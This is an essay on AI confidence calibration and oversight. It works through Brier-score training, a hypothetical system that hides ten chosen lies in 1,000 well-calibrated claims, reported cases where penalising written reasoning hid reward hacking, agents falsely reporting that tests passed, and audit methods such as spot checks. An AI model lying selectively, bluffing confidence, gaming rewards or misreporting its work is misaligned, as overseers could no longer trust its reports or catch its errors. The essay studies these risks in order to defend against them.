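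Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state its confidence after reasoning and answering, then subtracted the Brier score from that reward. They found that this greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds, while ordinary training made calibration worse.

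A little algebra shows why the two aims don't conflict. The expected reward is:

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

An honest model earns p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance. Some other scoring rules can reward a worse answer. The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. If a model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward under that rule would be about −0.19. It could get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

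*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how confident a model sounds by editing its answers instead of retraining it. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using a record of which earlier answers were right, and looks up hedges that match the corrected estimate. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. Across five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question the correction had been fitted to. AI judges rated how confident the wording sounded, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

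All these methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gives a false answer at 95% confidence. If the trainers recognise it as false, the reward is −0.9025. If they mistake it for a right answer, the reward is 0.9975, which is more than the 0.9025 an honest 95% claim earns on average. So although the Brier score severely penalises bluffing where trainers can check the answer, it encourages bluffing where a convincing error can fool them.

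### Ten lies in a thousand claims

The problems so far arise when a model can't estimate how likely it is to be right or can't put that estimate into words. A model that can do both could still deceive an overseer by stating false confidence only when that would help persuade the overseer of a particular falsehood.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and states 95% confidence in each. It makes 990 of them honestly, and 95% of those are right. It chooses to lie in the other ten.

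| | Claims | Expected to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 990 | 940.5 |
| Chosen lies | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940.5 (94.05%) |

The system's accuracy falls short of its stated confidence by less than one percentage point. An honest system's accuracy would also vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.69 percentage points

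The shortfall of 0.95 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. A conventional test at the 5% level would flag this system about 28% of the time. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall would need to check more than 4,000 claims with the same proportion of lies. The Brier score wouldn't help, because when every claim has the same stated confidence, it depends only on the number of errors.

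Even this assumes that the honest claims are right exactly 95% of the time. If they were right 96% of the time, the total would be 950.4 right answers out of 1,000, and the system would look almost perfectly calibrated. Michael and colleagues found substantial underconfidence on easy questions, so routine work could hide the dishonest claims without any planning. An auditor used to seeing accuracy fall nine points short of confidence would also be unlikely to investigate a shortfall of one point.

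Calibration describes a whole set of claims, so a well-calibrated system can still mislead a reader about particular ones. Suppose a system makes a thousand claims at 95% confidence, and about 950 are true, but the false ones include ten it chose in order to mislead. A reader who treats each claim as 95% likely to be true will judge the set accurately and still be misled about all ten. The system's good record may also make those ten more convincing, because it has earned the reader's trust.

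The example is a hypothetical calculation, and none of these studies found a model that lies so selectively. But it shows that a calibration test could reveal little if a model did.

### When nobody sees the outcome

People penalize advisers for confident mistakes if they find out about them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, varied how confident and how accurate advisers were. When participants could see the advisers' accuracy, those who were confident but inaccurate lost credibility. When that information was unavailable or cost something to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's past results, which could have revealed inaccuracy, when the adviser sounded more confident.

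Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found a similar penalty in judgements of witnesses. Witnesses lost more credibility for an error when they had been confident about it than when they had been unsure, and the less confident witness could even seem more credible afterwards.

These experiments involved human advisers and witnesses, and their results depend on people finding out when a confident claim was wrong. People who oversee agents often don't find out. If the payments engineer never learns that a change charged some customers twice, the agent loses no credibility for being overconfident.

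Calibration also gives an AI an excuse when a lie is discovered. Of a thousand claims made at 95% confidence, about 50 should turn out wrong, so a single lie looks like one of those honest mistakes. The AI could also state only 80% confidence in the false claim. Tenney's result suggests that people would then forgive the error more easily, and 80% might still be enough to get a change approved.

### A penalty on written reasoning

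Reading a model's written reasoning, the working that many models produce before they answer, may not expose a deliberate lie, because training can change that text without changing the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

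The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
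| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

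Training rewarded reasoning that lacked certain words, so the model used them less, and it didn't need a plan to hide what it was doing. The same could happen to admissions of doubt. When a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the model being trained can score higher by dropping the hedge while making the same mistakes. The Brier score instead compares stated confidence with the truth, but it can only do this where the truth is known.

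This small run wasn't part of any production model, and it concerned shortcuts rather than stated confidence. At the end, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning, so reading it remained worthwhile, but finding the rest required looking at the solutions.

Like Google, Anthropic has accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to this kind of pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and was at least the company's second such incident. The post argues that this makes it much less certain that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

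A model's reasoning can also give no warning of a false claim because the model may not have planned to deceive anyone. The forum post *why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any planned deception in their reasoning. A typical line before a false summary is "Let me summarize what I've done." The payments agent could likewise falsely claim that every test passed, and the engineer would find nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

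The same post reports that models which cheat more on agent tasks also invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. According to the post, this is weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, since the developer's priorities could explain both behaviors. Still, impossible questions are easy to write, and the payments company could include some when choosing an agent.

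### Catching a selective liar

The 1,000-claim example makes detection look harder than it needs to be, because it pools important claims with trivial ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims concern something serious, such as access to customer records, and the system lies only when the stakes are high, so all ten lies are among those 20. An honest system would be right on about 19 of them, while this one would be right on nine or ten. If an honest system's mistakes are independent, its chance of making at least ten in 20 claims is about one in 90 million.

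Scoring by stakes is therefore a strong reply to the worry about average calibration, as long as the company's high-stakes group includes the claims a liar would want to falsify. The company might class a claim about a logging setting as routine, even though that setting determines whether anyone can later see what the agent did. Grouping also can't expose a system that lies only once. At 95% confidence, one error in 20 claims is expected, so the company would have to verify each of the 20 claims individually. They make up only 2% of the total, so this may well be practical.

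For the routine claims, the company could check a random sample:

| Claims checked out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of ten lies | Chance of finding a single lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 260 | 95% | 26% |

These figures assume that every check is decisive and that the agent can't predict which claims people will check. Spot checks might also deter a system that would lose its access if caught lying, though a 5% risk of being caught may not deter it much if the lie is valuable enough.

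A false claim may be a lie or an honest mistake. A sample of 50 would contain two or three honest mistakes on average, and they would look much like lies. To tell them apart, the company could use the MASK benchmark's method and ask the agent about the same fact neutrally. If the agent then answers correctly, it probably didn't make the false claim out of ignorance. The agent's log may also help, since a report that every test passed is hard to explain as an honest mistake if the log shows a failed test.

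People in Sah's experiments stopped believing overconfident advisers when they could compare the advice with what happened. The company could make the same comparison possible by recording the stated confidence, the stakes and the eventual outcome for every claim an agent makes. The record would also show how far to discount an agent's percentages on each kind of work, which would help even if agents were overconfident but never lied.

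Such a record is reliable only if the agent's claims are marked accurately. In Meyer's test of biographical claims, a second AI compared each claim with Wikipedia and labelled 20 of them as contradicted. When the researchers checked those labels by hand, they overturned 15. A company that relied on automatic marking like this could wrongly accuse an honest agent three times for every real error it found. Some outcomes also become known only months later, and some never do, particularly if a lie persuaded someone not to check.

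The payments company can avoid part of the problem by checking some of the agent's claims itself. For example, it can rerun the tests on a machine the agent can't access and show the engineer the result, so it doesn't need a confidence score for the agent's claim that every test passed.
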